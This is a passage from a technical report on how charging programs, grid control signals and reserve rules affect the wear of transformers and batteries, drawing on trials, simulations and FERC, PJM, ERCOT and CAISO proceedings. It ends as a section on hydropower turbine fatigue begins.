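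Drivers who plug in when they get home start charging at different times. An off-peak price gives them all a reason to wait for the same hour, and a charging app can start charging every car as soon as the price drops.

*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 202 cars in Alberta. The researchers randomly assigned the cars to three groups. Owners in one group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Those in the second received the same payment at any hour but let software choose the charging times, and a control group had neither the payment nor the software. Few of the cars were near one another, so the researchers treated sets of ten as though each set shared a transformer. They added a typical household load and, each day, drew a capacity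 between 12 and 24 kilowatts for each set.

| | Off-peak price | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overload, peak hours | −70% | −66% |
| Change in overload, off-peak hours | +133% | −20% (not statistically significant) |
| Average maximum demand, compared with control | +24% | −17% |

The off-peak price moved charging out of the evening as intended, but the new night peak was larger than the old evening one. Managed charging reduced the evening overload without moving it into the night. Drivers overrode the software in only 44 of 5,743 sessions. But 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group left the experiment, nine of them because of a password problem. When Bailey and colleagues assumed that the cars that left would have charged like the control group, the benefit in peak hours shrank by about 14%. Real neighbours may also have more similar routines than the drivers in these groups,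 which would make overloads more frequent with or without the off-peak price.

The experiment measured energy above capacity, not ageing. If the control group's peak just matched the transformer's rating, a steady load 24% higher would add about 26 °C at the hot spot of the 1,100 kilovolt-ampere transformer, more than the air usually cools between evening and night. A peak of an hour or two would add much less because the oil heats slowly, and the rise would also depend on the load before the peak. The higher peak therefore makes faster ageing plausible, but a temperature calculation would have to confirm it.

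A British trial found the same effect when a company controlled the charging. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, recorded charging at 96 homes where software followed the electricity supplier's off-peak hours, typically 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. They used the data to simulate two local networks. A new peak appeared at about 1 a.m., and it exceeded the evening peak once about 30% of homes had electric cars. At its largest, it was between 2.4 and 4 times the evening peak. The threshold was the same in both networks, but both simulations used the same charging data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

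Charging software that follows electricity prices can also cost a utility more than unscheduled charging. Shuvo and Yilmaz, in *Demand-side and Utility-side Management Techniques for Increasing EV Charging Load*, simulated several charging methods on a busy transformer. In the 30th year, unscheduled charging cost the utility $3,285 in lost transformer life and blown fuses. The cost was $3,630 with a scheduler that chose the cheapest hours without limiting the transformer's load, and $772, including payments to drivers, with a similar scheduler that limited the load.

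### Correlated ageing across many transformers

Ten chargers on one transformer are a local problem that can have a local remedy, such as a larger transformer. Correlated ageing, by contrast, arises when many transformers serving separate customers age faster in the same period because a tariff, a charging program or the weather affects them all. Each transformer might still have an acceptable chance of failure while the utility faces more replacements at once than it can carry out.

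For example, a utility might own 10,000 transformers, each with a 1% chance of needing replacement in a given year. If the replacements are independent, it will need about 100 a year, and more than 120 in only about one year in 40. If a common cause instead lowers the chance to 0.5% in half of the years and raises it to 1.5% in the others, the long-run average is still 100, but the utility needs about 150 replacements in each bad year, so crews and stock for 120 would fall short half the time.

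Wheeler, Chevalier and Pandey (2025), in *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers*, model the path from load to failure for 1,386 transformers in rural Vermont. They start from real hourly meter readings, then add cars and heat pumps at random over 20 years. From the load and the weather they calculate each transformer's temperature, and from the temperature its effective age A, meaning the years of normal ageing that it has undergone. The cumulative probability of failure is

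F = 1 − exp(−(A/112)^3.5),

with constants that earlier researchers fitted to Australian transformers.

In the scenario with the fastest growth, 16% of the transformers fail within 20 years, but 75% have no ageing from overload. Many were larger than their customers needed, particularly those supplying a single house. This is good evidence that not every transformer on a popular tariff will wear out. However, the temperature model may underestimate how hot transformers get, in which case more of them will age from overload. With the model's published constants, a transformer at steady rated load settles only about 16 °C above the air, whereas the American reference conditions allow for a rise of 80 °C at the hot spot.

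The simulation also shows correlation caused by weather. Much of the winter ageing came from one very cold November day. Wheeler and colleagues suspect that people used electric heaters as well as heat pumps that day. The largest summer increases came on hot days. Cars in the model start charging at scattered times around the early evening, so the results do not include the synchronised charging that a shared off-peak price can cause.

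Managed charging does not necessarily prevent these failures. Shuvo and Yilmaz simulated 232 transformers over 30 years, assuming the utility replaced each one only after it failed. Managed charging reduced blown fuses from 237 to zero, but transformer failures only fell from 130 to 125. A fuse blows when the load exceeds an instantaneous limit, typically 180% of the rating, and managed charging kept the load well below that. Failures depended on accumulated age, and many of the transformers were already old when the simulation began.

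### What a fleet-level limit would have to count

A fleet-level limit bounds the combined or correlated ageing of many units. For local transformers, it would have to include the total life used, because faster ageing may take years to fully affect failures. For 10,000 transformers with an effective age of 50 years, the failure curve in the Vermont model gives about 63 failures in the year after another decade of normal ageing. If a new pattern of charging tripled the ageing rate for that decade and then continued, roughly 320 would fail in that year, even though more would already have failed.

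A total can hide large differences between transformers, so the limit would also have to cover the share near the end of life. Nominal life is a poor threshold for identifying them. On the same failure curve, a transformer at an effective age of 20.5 years, the nominal life in the IEEE guide, has only a 0.3% chance of having failed. The chance reaches 50% at about 101 years. A threshold based on the probability of failure over the next few years would give a utility a more useful list of units near the end of life.

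A utility then needs to compare both counts with its replacement capacity, which depends on crews, money and spare transformers. Rapson and Shaffer cite an American estimate from 2024 that delivery took up to two years and that prices had risen by 400% to 900% in three years. A utility facing a two-year wait has to order now for the failures it expects in two years. In the Vermont model's medium-growth scenario, a utility that can upgrade only ten transformers a year has to work at full pace from the start to prepare for failures around year ten, while one that can upgrade 20 a year can wait until the risk begins to rise.

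Shuvo and Yilmaz trained a reinforcement learning program to choose which of the oldest and most heavily loaded transformers to replace, at most one a month. With managed charging, replacing 22 transformers early reduced simulated failures from 125 to 89. The program was trained to minimise cost, with no limit on the number of units near the end of life.

### What utilities can measure

Some utilities already have much of the data for these counts. The Vermont cooperative had hourly readings from its customers' meters and records of home chargers and heat pumps. A utility can add up the readings from the homes on each transformer to get its load, then use a thermal model to estimate ageing from that load. To do this, it must know which homes are on which transformer. Two transformers in the Vermont simulation were certain to fail early even with slow growth. They may have been due for replacement,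 but Wheeler and colleagues note that the records may instead have contained a wrong rating or connection.

Lu, Brown and colleagues write in *Impact of Reactive Power Assumptions on Physics-Informed Assessment of Transformer Ageing* that many local substations in Britain still rely on occasional readings of peak seasonal load. A peak reading does not show how long the peak lasted or how hot the transformer's oil was when it began. Network records are also often incomplete, and many operators lack a detailed digital model of their networks.

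Network operators also have little data on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but adds to the current and therefore to the heat. Planners usually assume a fixed power factor, the ratio of useful power to total (apparent) power. If they assume 0.98 and the true value is 0.92, the current is 6.5% higher than they think and the heat from it about 13% higher. Lu and colleagues find that assuming a fixed value of 0.95 can overestimate or underestimate thermal stress, depending on the equipment in the homes.

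Measurements at the transformer would still not show which units are likely to age together, because that depends on which tariffs and charging programs customers use, and other companies may hold this information. In the British trial, the electricity supplier set the prices and a separate company scheduled the charging, with no information about the load on the local network. Samende and colleagues propose that the network operator allocate capacity to each charging company and pay it to spread out its demand. The payments would depend on load rather than transformer life used, so the operator would still have to calculate the ageing itself.

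## Grid batteries in PJM after the control signal changed in 2017

In January 2017, the US grid operator PJM changed the software that sent commands to other companies' batteries. As in the British charging trial, the party controlling the batteries did not own them. Every command still had to fit the power that an owner had offered, but the owners complained that the new pattern of commands would wear their batteries out early, which led to a legal dispute.

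The dispute went to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets. FERC's *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020) gives the fullest account of it. PJM's software was conventional automation with no learning controller. Most of the evidence on wear comes from companies with money at stake.

### A signal that returned to zero

Supply and demand on a grid never match exactly, so grid operators pay some power plants and batteries to correct small differences within seconds or minutes, a service called regulation. PJM measures the mismatch as area control error, the difference between actual and scheduled power flows to neighbouring grids, with a correction for frequency. It signals the providers to raise their output in a shortage and to lower output or absorb power in a surplus.

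In October 2012, PJM split this signal in two. RegA moved slowly and suited steam and gas plants, which can hold a new output for hours but take time to reach it. RegD moved quickly and suited batteries, which respond almost at once but soon run empty or full. To prevent that, PJM made RegD energy neutral, so that within 15 minutes a battery would absorb as much energy as it supplied.

Let r(t) be the power that PJM commands, positive when the battery discharges, and let t₀ be the last time the two amounts balanced. The battery's net discharge since then is

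E(t) = ∫ r(s) ds, from t₀ to t.

PJM's software steered the signal's net energy, E, back to zero within 15 minutes. Ignoring energy losses, a battery with maximum power P that has to return to its starting charge within a time T can drift from that charge by at most P × T / 2, because it needs half the time to come back. For a 10-megawatt battery with a 15-minute limit, that is 1.25 megawatt-hours.

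The neutral signal allowed developers to build batteries with high power and little stored energy. *Energy Storage in PJM* (Lee, 2017), a University of Pennsylvania report, cites the operators' argument that they had followed PJM's guidance and sized their projects for 15 minutes of continuous service. According to PJM's own history of the signal, which is less strict, RegD returned to balance in under 15 minutes about 95% of the time. By August 2016, PJM's territory had 46% of the country's operating grid-connected battery power.

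### Why PJM gave up strict neutrality

Neutrality could conflict with the purpose of regulation. If a shortage lasted longer than a few minutes, the software had to start recharging the discharged batteries while the grid was still short of power. PJM told FERC that this sometimes moved hundreds of megawatts of batteries in the wrong direction. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, PJM was then in effect paying slower plants to cancel out the batteries.

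PJM first reduced its purchases of the fast service in December 2015, when it lowered the cap on RegD's share of regulation from 62% to 40%, and to about 26% during certain morning and evening hours. On 9 January 2017, it changed the signal itself to what it called conditional neutrality. The new signal put controlling the grid's error first and returned batteries to balance only when system conditions permitted, over 30 minutes instead of 15. When slower plants had spare capacity, RegA deliberately over-corrected so that the batteries could recover their charge. Otherwise, the batteries had to keep charging or keep discharging.

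The change seems to have worked for the grid. In PJM data that Lee presents, dispatchers had to adjust the signals by hand far less often than in the same months of earlier years, and the median daily error moved closer to zero.

### How a longer signal can double the wear

A 10-megawatt battery that stores 5 megawatt-hours and starts half full can run at full power for 15 minutes in either direction. Suppose a signal keeps it at full power, discharging for the first half of each period and charging for the second. The table compares the wear from two such signals, using the square law for cycle ageing from the first section. One unit is the wear from a full-depth cycle.

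| Each hour | Balance every 15 minutes | Balance every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 4 | 2 |
| Depth of each cycle | 25% | 50% |
| Energy discharged | 5 MWh | 5 MWh |
| Wear | 0.25 units | 0.5 units |
| Total change in power at reversals | 160 MW | 80 MW |

Both signals stay within the same power limit and move the same energy, but the longer one does twice the damage. Real signals rarely require full power all the time, and a cell whose wear rises less steeply with cycle depth would be damaged less.

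The last row matters because of how PJM paid for regulation. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing* (2020) gives the formula, which amounts to

payment = MW × s × (C + F × m).

MW is the regulation capacity provided, s is a score for how well the battery follows the signal, and C and F are market prices for capability and performance. The mileage ratio m raises the payment when the signal requires more movement up and down. Utility Dive describes this as compensation for wear from frequent cycling. But mileage measures movement in power, while the wear in this example depends on how far the charge moves. The longer signal causes twice the wear with half the mileage, so a payment based on mileage would fall as wear increased.

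The example also assumes that the signal returns to balance. The Energy Storage Association, an industry group, alleged that PJM was sending batteries in one direction for up to an hour almost every day. During such an hour, the example battery would be full or empty after 15 minutes and unable to follow the signal for the other 45. PJM explained that its signals stayed at their limit more often in the downward direction, because it had separate reserves for shortages but relied on regulation first for surpluses. A battery would therefore have spent more of these long periods charging.

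### What the owners said about battery life

The Energy Storage Association filed its complaint on 13 April 2017. Two developers, Renewable Energy Systems Americas (RES) and Invenergy, filed another the next day. They objected that PJM had changed the signal without FERC's approval and had required batteries, but no other kind of plant, to operate in ways they were not designed for. They asked FERC to restore the old signal. The association later counted ten projects, totaling about 285 megawatts, that developers had designed for the 15-minute version.

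The most serious allegation, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's summary of the association's complaint, was that batteries could lose up to half of their useful life. Lee traces a figure of this size to an affidavit from Invenergy, which calculated that its batteries' operating temperature had risen by 43% and that this could cut their service life by up to 50%. The loss of life was a projection, since the new signal had run for only about three months, too short to observe such a loss. The temperature figure is hard to interpret without a starting point and a scale. A 43% rise from 25 °C gives about 36 °C, but the same percentage applied to the equivalent 77 °F gives about 43 °C.

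Other figures in the dispute measure lost performance or revenue rather than wear. RES reported a performance loss of about 11%, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication. PJM's average performance score for storage on RegD fell from 96% on 1 January 2017 to 93% on 20 January. Lee attributes the drop partly to batteries that were out of balance and partly to concerns about heat. A battery can score badly because it is full, even if it has lost no capacity.

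EDF Renewable Energy described a battery project that had cut its regulation offers by 25% to cope with the new signal. The project's net revenue had fallen by about 27% on average. This shows that an owner could give up income to extend battery life, though it is better evidence of the signal's financial cost than of battery damage. In the example above, reducing the commands by a quarter would lower the depth of each cycle from 50% to 37.5% and the wear from 0.5 units an hour to about 0.28, close to the original 0.25.

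AES, which owned batteries in Ohio and West Virginia, wrote to PJM in July 2017 that the batteries were doing twice the work for half the revenue and would not last as long. It also blamed PJM's changes for a 75% fall in the batteries' margins between 2015 and 2016. The new signal cannot explain that fall because it was introduced in January 2017. The earlier cut in RegD purchases and lower market prices may have contributed.

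Neither FERC nor Lee describes any affidavit evidence that includes a test of battery capacity before and after the change. By 2019, Invenergy was claiming "severe and irremediable damage" to its equipment, which it could have measured after two years of operation. PJM's independent market monitor replied that Invenergy had provided no evidence of the damage. The claim is physically plausible, because deeper cycles and higher temperatures both age batteries faster, but the size of the effect remains unproven.

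### The two orders of March 2018

FERC issued two orders on 30 March 2018. The first partly upheld the association's complaint. FERC found PJM's tariff (the approved document that sets prices and terms of service) unjust and unreasonable because it left out the parameters of the RegD signal and the method for comparing RegD with RegA. FERC also found that the switch to conditional neutrality had affected the ability of many providers, particularly storage, to stay in the market.

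FERC told its staff to hold a technical conference on the remaining issues, but it did not order PJM to restore the old signal. Inside Energy & Environment's *Coming Up FERC Conference on Storage Resources in PJM* (2018) points out that FERC also did not order an immediate filing to correct the tariff.

The second order rejected a payment system that PJM proposed in October 2017. PJM wanted to replace the mileage ratio with a measure of how much fast regulation helped the grid, and argued that the existing formula overpaid batteries. FERC ruled that payment had to reflect actual mileage, so batteries continued to be paid for movement. FERC based this ruling on its fair compensation rules and did not consider whether mileage was a good measure of wear.

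In May 2018, FERC's staff asked PJM and the storage association for more information before the conference (FERC, *Energy Storage Association v. PJM Interconnection, L.L.C*, 2018). The conference could have been a chance to examine the claims about battery life, but PJM and the complainants asked for settlement talks instead. At the end of the month, FERC put both the conference and the information request on hold.

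### A settlement that paid for lower scores

PJM filed the settlement in April 2019, and FERC approved it on 26 March 2020. It covered each "affected battery", a short-duration battery that met four conditions:

- It was operating before 9 January 2017.
- Its design assumed a return to neutrality within 15 minutes.
- The switch to 30-minute conditional neutrality had adversely affected it.
- It was still active in PJM's regulation market on 27 August 2018.

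The last condition excluded any battery that had already left the market, including one that had left because it was worn out.

For 42 months, the affected batteries would follow the 30-minute signal as it stood on 1 October 2018, rather than return to the 15-minute signal. If an owner offered regulation at a price of zero, PJM would treat the offer as accepted even if the market had not selected it. PJM would then base payment on the higher of the battery's current performance score and its average score over its last 100 hours of operation before the 2017 change. A battery with an old average of 96% and a current score of 93% would earn about 3% more than it would on its current score alone.

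PJM could suspend these terms for a battery whose recent average score fell at least 7% below its autumn 2018 level. A worn battery might reach that point, but the score measured how well the battery followed the signal, not how much capacity it had lost. The settlement contained no limit on cycles, temperature or lost capacity. Guaranteed acceptance could add wear, because a battery had to follow the signal in hours when the market would otherwise have left it idle.

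The market monitor and Dominion, a utility, opposed the settlement. Dominion objected that it would have to pay part of the cost and that FERC had never found that the batteries were damaged. The monitor argued that the revised signal respected the physical limits of RegD providers. RES replied that the record already contained uncontested evidence of degradation. PJM estimated the total cost at about $8 million, or roughly $190,000 a month.

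FERC approved the settlement as a package, which allowed it to judge the overall result without ruling on each disputed point, and it did not resolve the disagreement about wear. It concluded that the settlement's benefits outweighed the expense and uncertainty of further litigation, and noted that PJM had improperly made the 2017 change through its manuals. The approval therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim of a 50% loss of life, or any smaller figure.

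### A limit on history that only the software held

Energy neutrality limited PJM's commands based on the ones it had recently sent. A power limit could not do the same, since both signals in the table stay within 10 megawatts. An owner could keep cycles shallow by narrowing the battery's permitted range of charge, but the battery would then stop following the signal sooner and score worse. Only PJM, which issued the commands, could limit them over time without making the battery deviate from them.

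The limit was in PJM's control software but not in its tariff, and FERC had never required it. When FERC wrote its rules on paying for regulation in 2011, it declined a request to make grid operators report how far their signals drifted from neutrality, saying the request was outside the scope of that case. PJM considered the 2017 change a matter of reliability control that needed no tariff filing. The owners had built their batteries for an assumed duty cycle that PJM could change with a software update.

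A tariff could state that duty directly, for example as a maximum net energy over any 15 minutes, with a permitted share of exceptions and a payment for each one. The settlement only fixed the 30-minute signal for the affected batteries, so their owners knew what pattern to expect. Even a strict neutrality rule would restrict the depth of each cycle but not limit the battery's total use over its lifetime, because a battery that provides regulation for twice as many hours still completes about twice as many cycles.

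### One signal, then two products

In the settlement, the owners also agreed not to oppose a future single signal on the ground that it was not energy neutral. FERC accepted PJM's two-phase plan to replace the two-signal design in June 2024. The first phase began on 1 October 2025 and merged RegA and RegD into one signal for all providers. Olaleye (2025) explains in *Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Production Update* that PJM now scores providers only on precision, or how closely their output matches the signal. PJM (2026) calls the merged signal Reg or RegA, the name of the older signal for plants that can sustain their output, and providers can no longer submit RegD offers.

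The second phase split regulation by direction. PJM asks RegUp providers to raise their output above an agreed level and RegDown providers to go below it. PJM had planned to start on 1 October 2026 but moved the date with FERC's approval. The new products went live on 1 December 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase* (2026).

An owner can sell both products and have the battery follow the whole signal, as before, or sell only one. Lee had suggested this split in 2017 because it would let the owner of a nearly full battery stop selling downward regulation, which might remove the need for a neutral signal. Owners now have more control over how deeply their batteries cycle, but a battery that provides only RegUp gradually loses charge. Its owner has to decide when to recharge it, and that schedule affects wear as much as PJM's signal does.

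## Stored energy behind operating reserves in California and Texas

A large power plant can fail without warning, and forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand are sometimes wrong. Grid operators prepare for this by paying some plants and batteries to hold back part of their power, called an operating reserve, and supply it on request. The reserve has to last until another plant can take over, and how long a battery can supply it depends on how much energy the battery has stored.

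PJM once used a neutral control signal that returned batteries to their starting charge. The grid operators in California and Texas instead set rules for how much stored energy must back a commitment to provide reserves. This section draws on their rules, filings and monitoring data. Both operators use conventional optimisation software, with no learning controller.

### Enough power but too little energy

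Suppose a battery can discharge at 100 MW and holds 110 MWh. Its owner sells 20 MW of ordinary output and promises the other 80 MW as reserve. Every five minutes, the grid operator checks that the two add up to no more than 100 MW, and they always do. After three hours, though, the battery is down to 50 MWh. If a large plant fails at that moment and the operator calls for all 100 MW, the battery can supply it for only half an hour before it is empty.

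The power test would be slow to detect this. Five minutes at 100 MW uses only 8.3 MWh, so the battery could sell 20 MW for another two hours and still have enough energy for one five-minute interval at full power.

A stored-energy rule adds a second test. If E is the stored energy, E_min the lowest permitted charge, R the promised reserve and d the number of hours it must last, the rule is

E − E_min ≥ R × d.

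The owner of a battery with 50 MWh stored above its minimum and no other sales could offer 100 MW of reserves if the rules required the battery to sustain that output for half an hour, 50 MW if they required one hour, and 12.5 MW if they required four. Much of the dispute in Texas has been about how long that duration should be and whether to penalise owners who fall short.

### Texas batteries in the summer of 2023

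Battery capacity on the Texas grid grew from about 150 MW in 2019 to 3,518 MW in July 2023. By then, batteries supplied 82% of upward regulation and 65% of responsive reserve, which counters sudden drops in frequency. *NPRR Comments and Position Statement* (Woodfin and Seely, 2023) reports ERCOT's finding that, between 1 June and 24 August 2023, an average of about 24.75% of the batteries with upward reserve duties held too little energy to deliver in full for the hour. The median shortfall was about 7% of the hourly obligation.

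Many of these shortfalls were therefore small. ERCOT's draft rule would have allowed an average shortfall of 5 MWh over the hour from a battery committed to provide 50 MW of responsive reserve, and 7% of that commitment is only 3.5 MWh. Some batteries failed to deliver when ERCOT called on them, but other plants usually made up the difference, and ERCOT knew of no wider problems on the grid.

Less than two weeks later, on 6 September, the grid's frequency fell from 60 to 59.77 hertz in about 15 minutes, and ERCOT declared a level 2 emergency at 7:25 p.m., according to the American Public Power Association. ERCOT had already deployed several kinds of reserve. Woodfin (2024), in *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186*, adds that several batteries with reserve duties ran out of energy during the event, but does not say how many megawatts were missing. In its statement that day, ERCOT (2023) blamed high demand,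 weak wind and the sunset. The empty batteries probably tightened supply further, but these accounts do not show that they caused the emergency.

### A rule that lost its penalty

ERCOT had already proposed a stored-energy rule in June 2023, under the name NPRR 1186 (NPRR stands for nodal protocol revision request, a proposed change to ERCOT's market rules). For a reserve that might have to run for an hour, the required energy above the minimum charge would fall as the hour passed:

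E(t) − E_min ≥ R × (1 − t),

where t is the part of the hour that has gone by. A battery promising 50 MW would need 50 MWh at the start of the hour, 25 MWh halfway through and nothing at the end. If it had promised the same for the next hour, the requirement would then jump back to 50 MWh.

Two slower services required more stored energy. ERCOT's contingency reserve had to last for two hours, so a 50 MW commitment needed 100 MWh at the start of every hour. Non-spinning reserve, which often comes from plants that are switched off but can start within half an hour, had to last for four hours.

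The jump in required energy at the top of the hour could harm the grid. A battery that began with 100 MWh and supplied 50 MW of contingency reserve for an hour would have 50 MWh left, but it would need 100 MWh to start the next hour. Eolian, an independent generator, objected that the rule would force batteries to charge during a deployment and keep energy from the grid in emergencies. An August filing, *NPRR Comments* (2023), described a large plant tripping after ERCOT had already called on the batteries. ERCOT might then want more energy from them immediately, but the rule would ration it over the hour.

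Woodfin and Seely replied that nobody had to sell reserve. An owner could offer less of it, move the duty to another plant or avoid promising it for consecutive hours. But they accepted that ERCOT might want a battery to keep discharging during a shortage. ERCOT (2023) then changed the draft so that the energy requirement for both slower services started at one hour's worth and declined to zero. The 50 MW battery now needed 50 MWh for either service. The change freed stored energy for use in a shortage, but it no longer guaranteed that the services could last their intended two or four hours.

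The draft also made owners responsible for keeping enough charge and required ERCOT to report the larger failures. On 18 January 2024, the Public Utility Commission of Texas asked ERCOT to remove the owners' duty, after a discussion of reliability, battery development and possible discrimination against batteries. ERCOT's board also withdrew a companion proposal to take back reserve payments from batteries with too little energy. As Woodfin explains, ERCOT would now judge compliance by available megawatts alone, however briefly a battery could sustain them. The remaining parts, which let ERCOT's dispatch and planning software account for stored energy, took effect on 27 June 2024, according to ERCOT's *NPRR1186*.

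### Counting the energy every five minutes

ERCOT replaced this interim arrangement on 5 December 2025. Its software now chooses energy and reserves together every five minutes, using the charge that each battery reports. Skiles (2026), in *Impact of Energy Storage Resource (ESR) State of Charge (SOC)*, gives the test for a discharging battery, which in simplified notation is

E − P × Δt − Σ R_k × d_k ≥ E_min.

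P is the battery's ordinary output, Δt is the five-minute interval, and R_k is the battery's award for reserve k, which must last for d_k hours. The rule change NPRR 1204 introduced this calculation, and another, NPRR 1282, set the durations. The commission approved NPRR 1282 on 31 July 2025 (ERCOT, *PUCT Report*, 2025). Mago (2025) explains ERCOT's reasons for the durations in *NPRR Comments*. The last column of the table applies each duration to the battery with 50 MWh left.

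| Reserve | Duration | ERCOT's evidence | Largest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and responsive reserve | 30 minutes, up from 15 | 90% of 80 dispatch-software outages lasted 30 minutes or less | 100 MW |
| Contingency reserve | 1 hour, down from 2 | All but one of the ramp-related deployments lasted 30 to 60 minutes | 50 MW |
| Non-spinning reserve | 4 hours, unchanged | 61 of 65 deployments for forecast errors or plant failures lasted up to 4 hours | 12.5 MW |

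The other four non-spinning deployments lasted between four and ten hours, so even the longest requirement does not cover every case.

When a battery runs down under this system, the software reduces its award and looks for reserve elsewhere. If it cannot find enough, the price rises and everyone can see the shortage.

The four-hour requirement was the most disputed part. Jupiter Power, another independent generator, pointed out that an award lasts only five minutes, so a battery would have to hold 48 times the energy needed for the award. The company expected fewer batteries to be available for reserve when solar output falls in the evening. Plus Power's *NPRR Comments* (2025) objected that the four hours had previously been a test for entering the market, and that ERCOT did not apply it to any plant in real time. The independent market monitor opposed the rule change and proposed one hour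 for non-spinning reserve.

Stover (2025), in *NPRR Comments*, offered a compromise on behalf of the Texas Solar and Storage Association. ERCOT would enforce the energy requirement only when the total charge of all batteries and the grid's responsive capacity had both fallen below set levels. This fleet-level limit would leave each owner free of the requirement on most days. Its weakness is timing, because once the total charge is low, empty batteries can recharge only by drawing power from a grid that is short of it.

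Mago replies to the charge of stranded energy that the new software can turn reserve back into ordinary output in any five-minute interval if the energy is worth more that way. Because the software looks only five minutes ahead, dropping the durations would let it run batteries down and leave another plant to take over. The option to convert reserve is a good answer for emergencies, when prices are high, but a weaker one for ordinary evenings, when a battery may hold energy for hours because the price never rises high enough to release it.

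The requirement is also partly a price, so in a severe shortage the software will use the energy and leave the grid short of reserve. Mago considers this appropriate but agrees that ERCOT should monitor how often batteries give up long-duration reserve early in an event. ERCOT has promised to revisit the durations using real operating data, and analysts quoted by Utility Dive expected the commission to do so about a year after the December 2025 start.

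### California's half hour

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) requires much less stored energy. To let more kinds of equipment compete, CAISO (2010) proposed cutting the energy requirement from two hours to 30 minutes for spinning and non-spinning reserves and for regulation bought in real time. Regulation bought a day ahead would need 60 minutes. Utility Dive reports that the real-time market requires a provider to sustain its full award for at least 30 minutes, so the battery with 50 MWh could promise all 100 MW.

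Mago defends the longer Texas rule by arguing that the two grids differ. California can import power from its neighbours, and batteries there need at least four hours of storage to qualify under separate capacity rules. Texas has no such rules, and its grid is electrically separate.

CAISO has had more trouble estimating the charge itself. A battery that provides regulation gains or loses energy as it follows the signal, and CAISO's *Storage Workshop* (2022) acknowledged that the modelled charge could match reality better in that case. CAISO also warned, in its *Second Revised Straw Proposal Energy Storage Enhancements*, that batteries scheduled for regulation sometimes could not provide it because of their charge. It proposed to count the expected energy. Ignoring losses, the calculation for each hour is

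E_next = E_now − P − m_up × R_up + m_down × R_down.

P is the energy the battery is scheduled to supply over the hour (negative when it charges), and R_up and R_down are its regulation awards. The multipliers m_up and m_down are the estimated fractions of each award that the signal will use. If a battery provides 40 MW of upward regulation and m_up is 0.2, it loses 8 MWh an hour. A model without this term would overstate the battery's charge by 32 MWh after four hours.

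CAISO also wanted batteries with reserve awards to bid for energy in the opposite direction, so that the market could recharge a battery that had promised to discharge. FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2023) accepted a requirement that energy bids cover reserve awards, along with the change to the charge calculation. But that October, CAISO's *Energy Storage Enhancements State of Charge Implementation Update* (2023) reopened the question of how to do the calculation, partly because the approved method could produce negative prices for regulation. The paper's options included limiting regulation awards with a separate set of equations and changing nothing, and it left the choice open.

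A separate CAISO rule, the minimum state-of-charge requirement, protected planned evening output rather than reserve awards. The real-time market schedules only a short way ahead, so in the afternoon it could empty a battery that the day-ahead plan had scheduled to discharge after sunset. CAISO filed the requirement in March 2021. It covered only batteries under contract to guarantee enough capacity, and only during critical hours on the most constrained days. CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee (2021) called it a reasonable precaution for conditions the committee hoped would be rare.

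In May 2023, FERC (2023) extended the requirement until 30 September at the latest, to give CAISO time to introduce a replacement. Under the replacement, an operator can order a battery to hold its charge, and CAISO compensates the owner for missed sales, so the owner no longer bears the whole cost.

### Shortages that leave no trace

A later inspection may find wear, but a battery that was 10 MWh short at 8 p.m. and full again by midnight looks the same as one that was never short. The shortage does harm only if the grid operator calls on the reserve before the battery recharges.

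Suppose ERCOT needs a battery's full reserve in one hour out of 500, and the battery has too little stored energy to deliver it in one hour out of four. If the battery's shortages are unrelated to ERCOT's need, the battery fails to deliver in full about once in 2,000 hours. But batteries tend to discharge in the evening, when the Texas grid often has the least spare capacity. If ERCOT needed the full reserve only in hours when the battery was short, the battery would fail once in 500 hours.

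A July filing, also titled *NPRR Comments* (2023), questioned why ERCOT needed a rule about possible failures when it already had penalties for actual ones. One good reason is that reserves are rarely called on, so an owner could run short of stored energy for months before a penalty applied, and by then the grid would already have gone without the reserve.

Eolian also complained that ERCOT wanted to check batteries every hour, although ERCOT judged some other kinds of performance by monthly averages. A limit on stored energy has to hold whenever the reserve is on offer, because spare energy at 3 a.m. does not make up for a shortage at 8 p.m. in the way that cool hours can offset hot ones in a transformer.

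### What operators need to measure

ERCOT needs each battery's stored energy, minimum charge, power limits and award for every reserve to apply the five-minute test. For downward reserves, it also needs the maximum charge, because a full battery cannot absorb power. Since June 2024, owners have also had to report each battery's reserve duty for the next hour, according to ERCOT's *Additional Details for Implementation of NPRR1186* (2024). This gives warning of a shortage while there is still time to recharge. A later change, ERCOT's *NPRR1326* (2026), adds charge data to the display that tracks reserve capacity.

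The reported charge must also reflect the battery's present capacity. If a 200 MWh battery has lost 10% of its capacity to wear, a reading of 50% means it holds 90 MWh. An operator who used the original capacity would calculate 100 MWh.

ERCOT decides hours ahead whether to start extra power plants, so real-time readings are not enough. It relies on the charge that battery owners plan to have at the start of each hour. Skiles compared those plans with the measured charge on three days in May 2026. Many owners had submitted the same charge for every hour, even though their batteries emptied in the evening.

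| 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Planned fall in charge | Actual fall in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May | 6.2 GWh | 16.6 GWh |
| 12 May | 7.8 GWh | 18.5 GWh |
| 28 May | 7.1 GWh | 17.7 GWh |

The planning software did not account for most of the energy the batteries were about to supply, so it recommended starting other plants. For the hour ending at 9 p.m. on 9 May, it recommended starting 2,700 MW of capacity. When Skiles replaced the plans with the batteries' measured charge, the recommendations for that day disappeared, and those for the other two days fell sharply.

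In these cases the batteries had energy that the plans did not show. A flat plan can also show a battery as still charged at 10 p.m. when it may be nearly empty. ERCOT intends to review the inaccurate plans with the companies that submit them, and may change its software or rules if the plans do not improve.

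## Fatigue in hydropower turbines under automatic load control

Grid operators used hydropower to follow changes in demand long before they had large batteries, because opening or closing a ring of gates changes a turbine's output within seconds. But many turbines vibrate hard enough to cause fatigue when they run in part of their power range. A load controller that treats every permitted output as equally good can send a turbine through that range repeatedly. Most of the evidence in this section comes from investigations of a 2009 Russian accident, which involved conventional automation. A 2026 simulation uses a learning controller.

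### Why part load is rough

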